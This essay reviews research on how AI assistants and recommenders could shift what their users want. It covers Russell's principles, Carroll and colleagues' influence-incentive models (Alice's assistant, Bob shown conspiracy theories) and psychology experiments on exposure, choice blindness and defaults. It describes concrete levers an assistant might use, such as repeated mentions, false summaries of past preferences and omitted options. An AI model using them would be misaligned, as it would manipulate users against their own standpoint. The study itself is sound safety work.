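# Preference manipulation by AI systems: how a machine could change what its user wants

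## The problem: satisfying a preference or changing it

An AI system manipulates a person's preferences when it changes what the person wants by illegitimate means. People disagree about which means are illegitimate, but the worry behind the term does not depend on the answer. A machine whose task is to satisfy someone can change the world to better match what the person wants, or change what the person wants to better match the world as it is. If the machine's score measures only how well the two match, either method raises the score.

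Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned in *If We Succeed* (2022) that a machine might, by subtly influencing a person's surroundings, "gradually mold" that person's preferences "in directions that make them easier to satisfy". He added that human societies already know this problem from culture and propaganda. The machine could do this without any malice on its part or its makers', as long as preferences can change and changing them helps it achieve its objective.

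### What counts as a preference

"Preference" here means roughly what it does in economics, which is what a person would choose or rank higher from a set of options. Russell adopted this sense in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and, according to one reader's summary, *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, took care to distinguish it from happiness. He also avoids the word "values". In a passage that Gardels reproduces in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell explains that people take "values" to be about morality, while he means the desirability of anything at all, "from pizza to paradise".

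In the technical version, people have preferences among lotteries over complete futures. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability, and a complete future is the whole course of events, not just one purchase. Less formally, a person's preferences determine which life they would pick if they could watch films of the different lives open to them. A wish to eat healthily is a preference about how a long stretch of life goes, so one order of chips reveals little about it.

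*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reviews the methods used to find out what a person prefers. Economists often infer preferences from choices, which gives *revealed* preferences. Philosophers and some social scientists ask people directly, which gives *stated* preferences. Many fields also appeal to *idealised* or *endorsed* preferences, the ones a person would hold after careful reflection with full information and no pressure.

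None of these is reliable. People choose badly. In Russell's example, a chess player blunders into a forced loss, and a naive observer would conclude that the player wanted to lose. People also misreport what they want, and the phrasing of a question can sway the answer. The idealised version depends on what counts as good reflection. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge in emotional moments and not in calm ones, so choosing the right conditions for reflection already requires knowing the person's *meta-preferences*, meaning preferences about their own preferences. Someone who notices a racist instinct in himself and wishes it gone has a meta-preference. Other meta-preferences concern how a preference is acquired, such as a wish never to acquire one through subliminal messages.

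Franklin and colleagues report that commercial recommender systems, the software that selects which posts or videos a user sees, rely mainly on past behaviour because it predicted later behaviour better than ratings did. Behavioural data can show that a person has formed a new habit, but not whether they are glad to have it.

### Rewards, policies and horizons

Engineers usually express a machine's goal as a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each outcome. A *policy* is the machine's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training then searches for the policy with the largest expected total reward:

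E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ], added up over H steps

Here s₀ is the situation at the start, a₀ the machine's first action, s₁ the situation that results, and R the reward function. E is the average over everything that might happen under the policy. H is the *horizon*, the number of future steps that count towards the score. A system with a horizon of one step is *myopic*. For example, a myopic video feed is rewarded only for the next click. With a longer horizon, an action that brings little reward now can still be worth taking for its effect on later steps, which depend partly on the user.

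The formula uses the same R at every step. If R stands for what a person wants, the formula assumes that those wants stay the same from beginning to end. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call this the static-preference assumption and find it throughout AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want.

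### Russell's three principles and the trouble with plasticity

Russell's own proposal began as an answer to a different difficulty. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people write down an objective and the machine optimises it. He thinks this fails because nobody can specify the objective completely and correctly in the real world, and a capable machine will pursue the flawed version anyway. In Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, an essay that shares its title with the subtitle of the 2019 book, he restates the three principles with which he would replace the standard model. In paraphrase:

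1. The machine's sole objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Behaviour here includes commands, permissions and inaction. Russell makes the principles precise with the *assistance game*, a model in which a person knows the reward function and a machine has to maximise it without knowing it. The machine begins with a probability for each reward function the person might have and revises those probabilities as the two interact. Under the model's assumptions, this uncertainty removes the machine's incentive to resist being switched off, and in general the machine defers to the person's control.

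Preferences change with experience, which Russell calls *plasticity*. This is a problem for the first principle. If preferences were fixed, a machine could realise them more fully only by changing the rest of the world. Because they can change, it can meet its objective either by cooking a better dinner or by lowering the diner's standards. The other two principles do not obviously help. If the machine steers a person towards a few simple wants, it has less to be uncertain about, and the person's later behaviour is good evidence of the new wants. Franklin and colleagues conclude that any attempt to build on the first principle is "futile" unless it acknowledges that AI can change preferences.

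Forbidding preference change would not solve the problem. Russell notes that newborns lack the preferences of adults, and people probably acquire many of their preferences by adopting ones that would explain the behaviour of those around them. He is puzzled, though, about whether such change can be rational, since it makes one's future self less likely to do what one wants now. He also asks whether a machine that serves someone for years should satisfy the preferences the person has in 2022, those they have in 2035, or an average over time.

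One possible defence comes from the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, in which Russell argued that the first principle already covers people's wish to keep their independence. People do not want to become enfeebled, so a properly designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie their shoelaces for them. By the same reasoning, if a person objects to having her wants changed, the machine must count that objection among her preferences. This seems right, but if experience can wear down a taste for vegetables, it can presumably wear down a dislike of being influenced too. The reader's summary of *Human Compatible* reports another reply from Russell, that the machine should optimise the preferences themselves rather than a proxy. That would deal with a machine that fakes the signs of satisfaction, but it does less to stop one that produces real satisfaction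 by changing what people want.

### Alice and her assistant

Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, give an example of this. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

Even before the assistant has influenced anyone, it is unclear whether it should obey the earlier Alice, who anticipated this moment and left instructions, or the present Alice, who will eat the dinner.

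Carroll and colleagues then add the assistant's influence on Alice to the example. Suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and during training, soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than continually encouraging good habits. The policy that maximises her satisfaction then disregards her original request and supports a routine of unhealthy eating. The example stipulates that Alice ends up truly content, and she endorses what the assistant did. But when she made her original request, she might have found this outcome horrifying and called it manipulation.

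The usual checks would not detect a problem here. A satisfaction survey would show high marks, nobody would file a complaint, and the reward function measured what the developers meant it to measure. The fault is visible only from Alice's original standpoint, which she has since given up. But that standpoint isn't necessarily right. If her worries had been out of proportion, a friend who calmed them would have done her a kindness. Carroll and colleagues leave open which of her preferences should have authority.

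### Steering a choice, changing a belief, changing a want

People use "influence" for several effects that come apart, and arguments about AI and preferences often slide from one to another.

A canteen moves the fruit to eye level and the cake to a low shelf, and a customer in a hurry takes an apple. The canteen has steered her *choice*, but she likes cake as much as she did yesterday and would take it if the shelves were swapped.

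A man stops eating at the corner café after a colleague tells him it failed its hygiene inspection. His *belief* about the café has changed, but he still wants a cheap lunch that will not make him ill, and he would return if he learned that the story was false.

A woman with no interest in opera goes every month to keep her sister company. After a year she buys her own tickets. She has come to want to go, though the programme and what she knows about it may not have changed much.

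One rough test of whether a preference has changed is to offer the person the old options again, arranged as before and with the same information, and see whether they choose differently. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing ...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies nearly this test to recommender systems. An algorithm that introduces someone to an unfamiliar YouTube channel makes their next clicks easier to predict, since they will probably watch the follow-up videos. The post argues that the viewer has received information and that their preferences may not have changed.

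The test is easier to state than to apply to data. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief should generally not count as a change in someone's reward function, nor should a passing state such as not wanting breakfast straight after eating it. But they concede that current techniques for learning rewards from human feedback mix all of these together. In their example, "soothing Alice's health concerns" could mean persuading her that fast food is less dangerous than she feared, or getting her to care less about her health. One can assess the first by asking whether what the assistant told her was true, but the second may not involve any false statement.

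Behaviour also shapes preferences as well as following from them, so the customer who takes an apple every day because of where it sits may come to like apples. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out a gap in the version of the European Union's AI legislation then under discussion. The ban on manipulation covered the distortion of a person's *behaviour*, so a system that shifted preferences with no immediate effect on behaviour could escape it. The paper proposed adding preferences to the text.

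### Influence that nobody planned

A political consultant who uses software to sway voters intends to influence them, but an AI system can also learn to influence its users without anyone intending it, because training rewarded it. This second case is harder for AI safety, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) concentrate on it in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describing two ways it can arise. Developers train language models to imitate human writing, which contains plenty of manipulation. Developers also optimise systems for human feedback such as approval, clicks or watch time, and manipulation can raise all of those. The paper's example is a recommender that draws viewers into a long video series. After losing interest, the viewers keep watching because of the hours they have already put in.

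A system has an *influence incentive* when changing the user would raise its score, whether or not anyone intended that. The system may still never act on the incentive, because it lacks the data, training or capability. Carroll and colleagues therefore reserve the word "intent" for systems that reliably act on such incentives through something like planning. They use the word without making any claim about minds or moral status, and they hold designers responsible either way.

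### From feeds to assistants

The concern became widely known through the example of social media. In *Human Compatible*, Russell considered algorithms that choose content to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what appears. He wrote that the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like to click on. A platform can show predictable users items they are likely to click, and people with more extreme political views, he wrote, tend to be more predictable. The consequences he listed include a resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of NATO.

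The 2019 passage says "more predictable", where his 2022 sentence says "easier to satisfy". The earlier phrase is narrower, though the two are nearly equivalent for a machine rewarded for clicks. The 2019 passage also makes a stronger claim, because it describes something already happening rather than something a machine might do. The forum contributor accepted the argument in principle but asked for evidence that it was happening.

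Russell also made the charge with Groth and Nitzberg in a Wired opinion piece, *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* (2019). They traced the harm to designers' mistaken assumption that human tastes are fixed, and wrote that Facebook had reshaped society "without apparent intent to deceive". In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, argued in technical terms that training recommenders over long horizons creates a direct incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy.

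By then the argument no longer depended on feeds. Russell's 2022 sentence covers any machine that serves a person, the 2023 paper on manipulation treats language models alongside recommenders, and Alice's helper is an assistant she talks to. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) extend the concern to AI therapists and romantic partners, on which some users come to depend as a main source of emotional support. Kanwal and Tran also find that much of the alignment literature still treats human preferences as fixed targets.

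## How surroundings and past choices change what people want

A machine can change what people want only through things it controls, such as what they see and do. Franklin and colleagues diagram these routes with four parts: preference, behaviour, capability (a person's mental and physical skills) and *choice architecture* (the surroundings in which people act). Surroundings affect preference directly, while behaviour and preference affect each other. Capability matters because people on average prefer activities they find easy, so someone who gains or loses a skill may come to like different things.

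The diagram shows the directions of these effects but not their sizes, which have to come from experiments. Most of the experiments measured something narrower than a want, typically a rating on a short scale a few minutes after the event.

### Repeated exposure

In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed participants made-up words, Chinese-like characters, and yearbook photographs of men they did not know. Some items appeared once or twice, others as many as 25 times. Participants then guessed how favourable the meaning of each word or character was, or rated how much they might like the man in the photograph. Items that had appeared more often got better ratings, even though participants had learned nothing about them and got no reward for looking at them. The early repetitions made the most difference. Psychologists call this effect of repetition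 the *mere exposure effect*.

Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis pooled more than 200 experiments and found the mere exposure effect reliable but modest. *Stimulus Threat and Exposure Context Modulate the Effect of Mere Exposure* reports that the effect extends to abstract shapes, faces and people whom participants meet in the laboratory, and it describes two common explanations. One is that an unfamiliar thing might be a threat, and repeated exposure without harm removes the worry. The other is that people process familiar things more easily, and this ease feels pleasant.

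Repeated exposure can make people like something more, but too much can have the opposite effect. *Headlines win elections*, an experiment on invented news coverage and voting, summarises earlier work in which about 10 showings reliably increased liking, while 30 or more reversed the effect for some kinds of item. A two-factor account in *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* attributes the decline to boredom, which may set in sooner with simple things than with complex ones. Spacing also mattered in the memory experiments of *When twice is better than once*, where people came to like repeated items only when other items appeared in between.

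A more serious limit is that the effect of exposure depends on how much a person likes something to begin with. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* (2015), Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues had people smell the same odours over several sessions. Ratings of the neutral and mildly pleasant odours rose, while ratings of the unpleasant and very pleasant ones did not change, although participants became more familiar with all of them. So exposure may create a mild liking where there was indifference, but this study is poor evidence that it can turn dislike into liking.

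Exposure may increase liking only when people are aware of what they see, although some earlier researchers claimed that it works below awareness. In *Exposure Is Not Enough*, de Zilva, Vu and colleagues (2013) used a visual technique that keeps an image out of awareness for a controlled time, and checked on every trial whether it had worked. Liking rose only for images that participants had consciously seen.

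An assistant could make a user like something more by mentioning it repeatedly. This effect appears when people start out neutral about a thing and see it a moderate number of times, with gaps in between. An assistant that mentioned the same restaurant or public figure every few days, in otherwise useful answers, would come close to these conditions. The user would see every mention but might never notice how often the subject came up. Displaying a predicted rating beside an item can also move the user's own rating towards the prediction, an effect researchers have studied mainly in recommender systems.

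### Liking what one has chosen

Jack Brehm's 1956 experiment started a long line of research on how choosing affects liking. Participants rated a set of household appliances, chose between two of them, and rated the set again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen appliance and fall for the rejected one, which psychologists call the *spreading of alternatives*. The usual explanation is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that rejecting something attractive is uncomfortable, and people relieve the discomfort by deciding that it wasn't so attractive.

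For half a century, researchers treated the spread in people's ratings after a choice as evidence that choosing had changed what they liked. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that the same spread would appear even if nobody's liking had changed. Suppose a woman rates two albums 7 out of 10. She likes the second slightly more, but ratings are noisy and hers don't show the difference. Offered a choice, she will probably take the second album. When she rates them again, the second will probably come out ahead, perhaps by 8 to 6. The researcher then mistakes a preference she already had for one that her choice created.

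The objection requires only that ratings are unbiased but imperfect and that preferences at least partly guide choices. Chen and Risen supported it with a mathematical proof and an experiment in which participants rated everything twice before choosing. The spread between the two ratings still appeared, even though participants had not yet made the choice that was supposed to cause it.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the standard experiment 10,000 times with imaginary participants whose true preferences never changed. The ratings of chosen and rejected items still spread apart, and more so after hard choices than after easy ones. Dissonance theory predicts this larger spread after hard choices, and researchers had long treated it as evidence for the theory.

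The replies to Chen and Risen do not dispute that the old design was flawed. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's proof was incorrect as stated, but recovered part of the result. They also pointed to rating spreads in experiments that avoid the problem. Izuma and Murayama describe one such experiment from 2010, in which participants believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two thousandths of a second. The screen had actually shown strings of nonsense letters, so the choices could not reflect any existing preference. Participants still raised their ratings of the destinations they thought they had picked, but ratings did not change when a computer did the picking.

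Izuma and Murayama pooled four results from studies that controlled for the flaw and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of conventional studies. A later meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, was more favourable and concluded that choosing does change preferences. But *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports an experiment in which participants compared the items directly, and it found no change.

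These studies mostly used ratings of imaginary purchases and trips, and economists wanted to know whether the effect holds when the stakes are real. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) tested this with gambles for real money. Participants first chose between a target gamble and one that was plainly better or plainly worse. This let the experimenters randomly determine whether people took or rejected the target, without deceiving anyone. Participants then chose between the target and a new gamble that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. If taking something makes people like it, those who had taken the targets should have favoured them in the second round.

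The analysis covered 586 people and excluded those who had picked a plainly worse gamble. Out of eight second-round choices, people who had taken the targets chose them 6.05 times on average, and people who had rejected them chose them 6.02 times. This is a clear null result but a narrow one, because a gamble with printed odds and payoffs leaves much less room for reinterpretation than a holiday destination known only by its name. Alós-Ferrer and Granic also did not test the painful choices between attractive options that dissonance theory is about.

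If choosing something does make people like it slightly more, an assistant could produce this effect by asking a user to pick between two hotels she likes about equally. She might become slightly fonder of the one she picks. Booking the same hotel without asking her might not have this effect, because the feeling of having chosen seemed to matter in the 2010 experiment.

### Defending a choice one never made

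In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had not chosen, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of 354 trials, or at most 26% when everything they reported afterwards is counted. They noticed swaps no more often when the two faces were very different than when they were similar.

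Participants justified the swapped photographs with as much confidence and detail as their real choices. Some cited features that only the substituted face had, which could not have been their reason for the original choice. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect with jam and tea. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

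People can miss a swap without acquiring a new preference, so Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, had participants rate each face individually after they had made all their choices. When there had been no swap and no explanation, participants rated the face they had originally chosen 0.68 standard deviations above the one they had passed over. The gap was 0.91 when they had explained a genuine choice and 0.38 when they had explained a swapped one. The false feedback had moved ratings towards the face participants believed they had chosen.

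The same experiment also raises the main doubt about choice blindness, which is whether people who don't mention a swap have failed to notice it. During the task, 12 of the 32 participants reported a swap. Another 12 mentioned it only when a questionnaire later asked whether there had been any problems. Some of this second group may have been guessing, but others may have noticed during the task and been too polite or unsure to speak up.

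The Lund group applied the method to politics during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked people how they meant to vote and surveyed them on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. The experimenters then used sleight of hand to alter the answers so that the total put each person in the opposite camp, and invited them to discuss the altered answers. Participants spotted no more than 22% of the changes, and 92% accepted the false total as their own. When asked again about their vote, 48% were open to switching coalitions, whereas opinion polls had put that share at 10% at most.

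Being open to a switch is a smaller change than voting differently. The trick directly changed what participants believed about their own earlier answers. Any change in what they wanted politically came afterwards, as they argued for positions they thought were theirs.

An assistant that remembers conversations, summarises them and acts for its user could do something similar without sleight of hand. If its record is wrong, it might tell a user that she prefers aisle seats or has always favoured a cautious investment plan, and she may accept this and give reasons for it. This extrapolates from experiments that used photographs and paper forms. A user with access to the original conversation could check it, but the experiments suggest that many people would not think to do so.

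### Defaults and habits

A *default* is what happens if a person does nothing. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate. When the form counted them as donors unless they opted out, 82% remained donors. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% of them agreed to donate.

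The default had a very large effect on choice, but this does not show that it changed what anyone wanted. The third group's answers suggest that most people were already willing to donate and that the opt-in form hid this. People may keep a default because changing it takes effort or because they read it as a recommendation, and neither requires a new preference. If the same people were later given a form without a default, they might well answer as they would have at the start.

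A default could change what people want more lastingly if it led them to repeat the same action. In *Incentives to Exercise* (2009), Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy paid students to go to the gym several times during a month, to test whether they would keep going once the payments stopped. Attendance stayed higher afterwards, entirely because of students who had not been regular visitors before. In a similar experiment, reported in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance* (2015), Dan Acland and Matthew Levy also found that attendance stayed up after the payments, but much of the gain disappeared over the winter break. Attendance is also an imperfect measure of wanting, since people can keep up a routine without enjoying it, or drop something they enjoy because their timetable changes.

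Assistants constantly set defaults, such as the draft reply, the pre-filled shopping basket and the route home. They also affect capability, the fourth part of the diagram. An assistant that plans every meal and writes every difficult letter leaves its user with less practice at both. If people prefer what they find easy, cooking and letter-writing will become less appealing to her without any persuasion. An assistant that teaches her to cook may instead give her a taste for it. Franklin and colleagues also discuss *friction*, which means making an action slower or more complicated than it needs to be. Three extra screens before a purchase are a small obstacle on one day, but over a year they could determine which habits form.

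### Wants that shrink to fit

In Aesop's fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The political philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe *adaptive preferences*, which shift to match what a person can get. Strictly speaking, the fox changes a belief about the grapes, so a fox that stopped liking sweet things would be a better example. Elster distinguished this adaptation, which happens without the person intending or noticing it, from deliberate character planning, in which someone sets out to want less, as a Stoic might.

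Elster also distinguished preferences formed by adaptation from those formed by learning. Someone who moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer city life may have learned something by trying both. If so, the preference should survive a move back to the country. If it reverses as soon as the available options do, Elster counts it as adaptive. This test resembles offering the old options again, but it checks what a preference depends on as well as whether it has changed.

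The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) he cited a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, though the widows were a notably deprived group. Sen concluded that reported satisfaction is a poor guide to how well off people are, because deprived people may learn to expect little. Martha Nussbaum made a related case in *Women and Human Development* (2000), partly through the life of Vasanti, an Indian woman who had thought her husband's violence was painful but something women had to put up with.

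This evidence comes from surveys and life histories, so it cannot isolate a cause as an experiment might. A widow who calls her health good may still want to be well. Her beliefs about what counts as good health may set a low standard, or she may see no point in complaining to a surveyor. Explaining how an adapted preference arose also does not settle whether it deserves respect.

An AI system could change what a person wants by changing which options she thinks she has. For example, an assistant might always leave out distant jobs or difficult courses, perhaps for the good reason that she had turned such things down before. She would then think she had fewer options, and after a few years she might not miss the others.

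*A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) models people as adopting the "worldviews" from which they will judge their own experiences, whereas economists usually take preferences as given. People in the model evaluate an outcome from both their present worldview and the one they expect to have, and a trait called *mindset flexibility* determines how much weight each gets.

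In a simple case with two possible actions, which Bernheim and colleagues analyse in their appendix, the person picks a new worldview α′ to make this sum as large as possible:

(1 − λ) · U(α′, z(α′)) + λ · U(α, z(α′))

Here α is her present worldview, a number between 0 and 1, and z(α′) is what she would do if she held the new worldview α′. U is how good that action looks from a given worldview. The first term is how good the action would look to her future self, and the second is how good it looks to her now. A flexible person has a low λ, which gives her future self's view more weight.

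For example, suppose a woman can spend her evenings at home with a very good entertainment service or go out with friends. If the number α represents her worldview, an evening at home is worth 10α to her and an evening out is worth 6(1 − α). Her α is currently 0.3, which makes an evening at home worth 3 and an evening out worth 4.2, so she goes out.

Now she considers what sort of person to become. If she becomes a complete homebody (α′ = 1), her future self will value the evenings at 10 and her present self values them at 3. If she becomes fully sociable (α′ = 0), the two values are 6 and 4.2. With λ at 0.5, the homebody's life scores 6.5 and the sociable one 5.1, so she becomes a homebody. With λ at 0.9, the scores are 3.7 and about 4.4, so she stays sociable. If the service were worth 5α instead of 10α, she would stay sociable even with λ at 0.5, because the scores would be 3.25 and 5.1.

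In this model, people move towards preferences that are convenient given what they expect to be available. An assistant that made one way of living much easier or more pleasant could change what its user wants without lying to her or hiding anything, and she might be right to go along with it. Bernheim and colleagues offer the theory as a possible explanation for a range of observed behaviour, but it includes no measurement of the rate at which real people adopt new worldviews.

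### How small steps add up

To see why the rate matters, suppose a listener would give jazz a 3 on a nine-point scale, and a music service plays what would suit someone who gives it a 7. Each session moves her taste 5% of the remaining distance towards 7. The first session moves it by 0.2 of a point, which she could hardly notice and could not record on a scale of whole numbers.

After n sessions, the remaining gap is 0.95ⁿ of the original gap. Ten sessions close about 40% of it, and 30 sessions close 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, which puts her at 6.1. The change in any single session was too small to notice, and if she compared each day only with the day before, she would never find when her taste had changed.

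The 5% rate and the steady movement are both assumptions, and nobody has measured the true rate for real tastes and real assistants. Strong likes and dislikes may hardly move, as with the odours, and some things start to become tedious after about 30 repetitions. Tastes may also pull back towards where they began. If each session also drew the listener's taste 5% of the way back to its starting point, her taste could never move past halfway. It would have covered 48% of the gap after 30 sessions. If the service then stopped, her taste would return to within about a tenth of the gap from its starting point in the time another 30 sessions would have taken.

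### Momentary ratings and lasting wants

Few researchers have checked how long any of these shifts last. *When Flexibility Is Stable* reviews early studies that did so for choice-induced change. In a study of books, the spread between chosen and rejected items held steady for the 30 minutes that researchers tracked it. A study of jobs found no spread at first, a reversal after four minutes that looked like regret, the expected spread after 15 minutes, and no spread after 90. Both studies used the older design that Chen and Risen criticised, so even the positive results are uncertain.

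*Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (Sharot, Fleming and colleagues, 2012) has the longest follow-up. Students rated 80 holiday destinations, made hypothetical choices between pairs they had rated equally, and rated all the destinations again immediately afterwards and two and a half to three years later. Their ratings of the chosen destinations were still higher after the delay. Watching a computer choose made no difference to a control group's ratings.

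But only 18 of the 39 students took part in the follow-up, nine in each group. Izuma and Murayama also object that the control group made its own choices years after the first session, when ratings and choices might have been more or less noisy than before. They also note that the paper reports no significant difference, at the follow-up, between the shift after real choices and the shift that the statistical flaw alone would produce. The students were also rating places they had only imagined visiting. Sharot and colleagues cite earlier work in which experiencing the chosen option reduced its inflated rating, while the rejected option's rating stayed low.

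Studies of choice blindness conflict on how long the changes in preference last. When 25 of the participants in the experiment by Taya and colleagues rated the faces again about two weeks later, the effect of the swaps had disappeared. The rating gap between chosen and unchosen faces was almost the same in all three conditions (0.54, 0.58 and 0.55). In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues found that shifts in political opinion lasted at least a week and were larger among participants asked to argue for the altered answers. Perhaps people remember the arguments they made for a position, but have little to remember about why one face seemed nicer than another.

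There is good evidence that exposure and false feedback can change people's ratings in the short term, and reasonable evidence that choosing has a small effect. There is little evidence that any of these creates a lasting want. The gym studies come closer to showing this because they measured what people did over weeks, but a holiday undid much of the change.

Experiments of this kind may also understate what an assistant could do, because researchers typically intervene only once. An assistant that someone uses every day could renew a shift before it faded, and the person's behaviour would look much the same as if her underlying taste had changed. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to take the assistant away for several weeks, offer her the old options again and see what she chose.

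## Why an optimising machine gains from changing its user

Whether an assistant gains anything from changing its user depends on how its designers calculate its score.

### Incentives in causal diagrams

One way to check whether a machine gains from changing its user is to draw a *causal influence diagram*. It has a node for the machine's decision, one for its score and one for every other relevant factor, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer who cares how her students do in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Her decision affects attendance, which affects the test results. Illness among the students also affects attendance, but her decision doesn't affect who falls ill.

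The lecturer therefore has a *control incentive* over attendance but not over illness. The definition compares the expected score of the best policy with the expected score if the decision stayed the same but the variable took the value it would have had under a different decision. If the two differ, part of the score comes from the decision's effect on that variable. An earlier, looser definition required only that the decision-maker would benefit from controlling the variable, whether or not it could. By that standard, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign, even when no move could bring this about.

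The same test works for a system that chooses between balanced and angry posts and earns a point per click. A reader with moderate opinions clicks on 6 balanced posts a day, or on 5 angry ones. Angry posts make her opinions angrier, and she then clicks on 8 angry posts a day. Leaving aside the time this takes, showing angry posts is the best policy, with a score of 8. If she saw the angry posts but had the opinions that balanced posts would have given her, the score would fall to 5, so the system has a control incentive over her opinions. If the change in her opinions didn't affect her clicks, balanced posts would be the better choice, scoring 6 rather than 5.

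In the diagram, a path runs from the posts through her opinions to the clicks. Carey and colleagues prove that a control incentive requires such a path, so a diagram without one rules the incentive out. But a path can't establish the incentive without numbers, because arrows show that one thing affects another, but not how much or in which direction. If angry readers clicked less on everything, the arrows would be the same, but the system would have a reason to keep her opinions moderate.

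The proof covers a single decision, but a feed or an assistant makes thousands, and its user may change slightly from one to the next. Later work by Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, calls a closely related idea an *instrumental control incentive*. According to Carroll and colleagues, that work also considers one decision at a time.

### A model in which wants can change

The usual model for a series of decisions is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next situation, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues (2024) extend it to the *Dynamic Reward MDP* (DR-MDP), which adds a set of conditions the person might be in. Each condition, written θ, has its own reward function R_θ. An action can change the situation, the person's condition, or both.

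Carroll and colleagues call θ a "cognitive state". It includes anything that affects how the person judges an event, so a change in θ may be a change of belief or mood rather than preference. A person can score the same event differently in two cognitive states, so the policy that scores best in one state may score badly in the other.

A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The designers then can't simply choose a policy that every version of the person would rate best. They have to decide which version's judgement counts, and the DR-MDP does not specify this.

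The paper also defines influence, relative to how the person's reward function would develop if the machine always did nothing. A machine influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the different ways the reward function could develop. A scoring rule creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under the rule influences the person.

This definition is broader than a control incentive because it includes side effects. Carroll and colleagues imagine a machine that is rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. Its reward does not depend on the user, but its actions may still change her. They prefer the broad definition because unplanned changes can also do harm. The definition's weakness is its baseline, since it is not obvious what "doing nothing" means for a service that has to show its users something.

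### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a machine either shows conspiracy theories to a user called Bob or does nothing at each step. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his original outlook or leaves him there.

The original Bob gives −100 to any step in which the machine shows him conspiracy theories and 10 to any step in which it does nothing. The converted Bob gives 100 to a step with theories and −100 to a step without. (The values for doing nothing come from the paper's second example, about a personal trainer, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.) The DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous because the machine should never show the theories according to the original Bob's reward function, but should always show them according to the converted Bob's.

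Suppose the designers simply add up Bob's reactions as they happen. The machine then maximises the *real-time reward*, in which the person's condition at each step, θₜ, determines the reward for that step:

E[ R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ], added up over H steps

If the machine always shows the theories, the original Bob judges the first step and the converted Bob judges all the others. The total is −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100(H − 2). If it never shows them, the total is 10H.

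| Number of steps (H) | Always show the theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influence is optimal when 100(H − 2) is greater than 10H. This is true when H exceeds about 2.2, so for horizons of three or more steps, which agrees with the paper's main text. A table in the appendix lists influence as optimal at every horizon in this example, but that does not fit the numbers for one or two steps.

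A stronger objection from Bob would only delay the result. Let c be the one-off cost of influencing him, g the reward for each later step, and b the reward for each step of doing nothing. Influence wins when

H > (c + g) / (g − b), provided that g is greater than b.

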